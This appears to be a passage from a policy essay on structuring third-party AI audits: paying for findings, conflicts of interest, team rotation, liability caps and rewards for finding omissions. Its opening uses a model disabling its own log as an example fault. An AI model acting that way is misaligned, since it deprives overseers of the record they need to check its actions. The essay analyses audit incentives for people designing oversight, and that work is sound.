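Teams can still profit by exaggerating how serious a real fault is. A third team can confirm that a model disabled its log, but it may have no good way to decide whether that fault is serious or minor. The board should define severity categories in advance and pay once for each underlying cause, so that a team can't earn more by reporting one fault as five. Teams will still argue over borderline cases, which will delay some reports and take staff time away from testing.

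### Trading a finding for a job

In the earlier example of an evaluator who hoped to join a developer, leniency was worth $960,000 to her, and a one-year wait cut that to $648,000. When she accepts the job, the board also has a checking team repeat all her tests from the past year, and she loses the job if the team finds that she altered a result. A 90 per cent chance of detection cuts the value of leniency further, to about $65,000, before counting the risk to her reputation. If five evaluators a year leave for developers, their salaries cost the board about $2m and the repeat tests another $1m.

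But she may not need to alter a result. If she notices something odd and decides not to pursue it, the checking team has no test to repeat and could find the fault only through its own search, so her silence is still worth more than $500,000. The board could require evaluators to record every lead they drop and give the list to the checking team. That would help if she had already discussed the lead with colleagues, but not if she had never mentioned it to anyone.

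### Where the rules undermine one another

Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink an already small pool of teams. Each developer in this design needs at least three teams without a conflict, one to lead, one to check and one to reproduce disputed faults. If former jobs, investments and family ties rule out 30 per cent of the pairings between teams and developers at random, there is about a 6 per cent chance that at least one of the five developers has too few eligible teams. If the rules exclude half the pairings, which is possible if they cover the past four years, the chance rises to 54 per cent. The board would do better to exclude individuals wherever it can and whole teams only for ownership or large contracts.

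Rotation wastes expertise for the same reason. If learning a developer's systems takes $1m of a lead team's first-year budget, changing teams every year would waste $5m a year across the industry, compared with $1.7m for three-year terms. Longer terms give friendships more time to form, especially when evaluators work at the company's offices. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, called this kind of embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in her interview with Krywko. Lead teams are embedded despite that risk because they need to know the staff, and the design relies on separate checking teams that never work on site.

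Liability can make auditors less candid. If an auditor writes "we had doubts about this result", a future claimant's lawyer could quote it against them, and auditors of online platforms may already have left out conclusions for fear of being contradicted. The law could forbid courts to treat a published doubt as proof of carelessness, but auditors might then protect themselves by publishing every doubt they could think of. The $1m charge for omissions also encourages this. Lead teams should therefore have to rank their concerns and estimate how likely each one is, so that they can't hide an important fault among 200 trivial ones.

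The liability cap also means that if a model injures many people after an honest but mistaken audit, the victims can recover only $7m in total from the audit team, and would have to seek the rest from the developer. A higher cap would compensate them better, but small non-profit teams might be unable to insure against it, and the board would struggle if it lost even one of its eight teams.

Publication also uses up tests, so the board must either delay it or keep paying for new ones. Rewarding checking teams for finding omissions also gives them a reason to keep their best methods from the lead teams, which could have used those methods to find the faults themselves. The board could withhold payment for an omission until the checking team hands over the method it used, and then give that method to every lead team for the following year.
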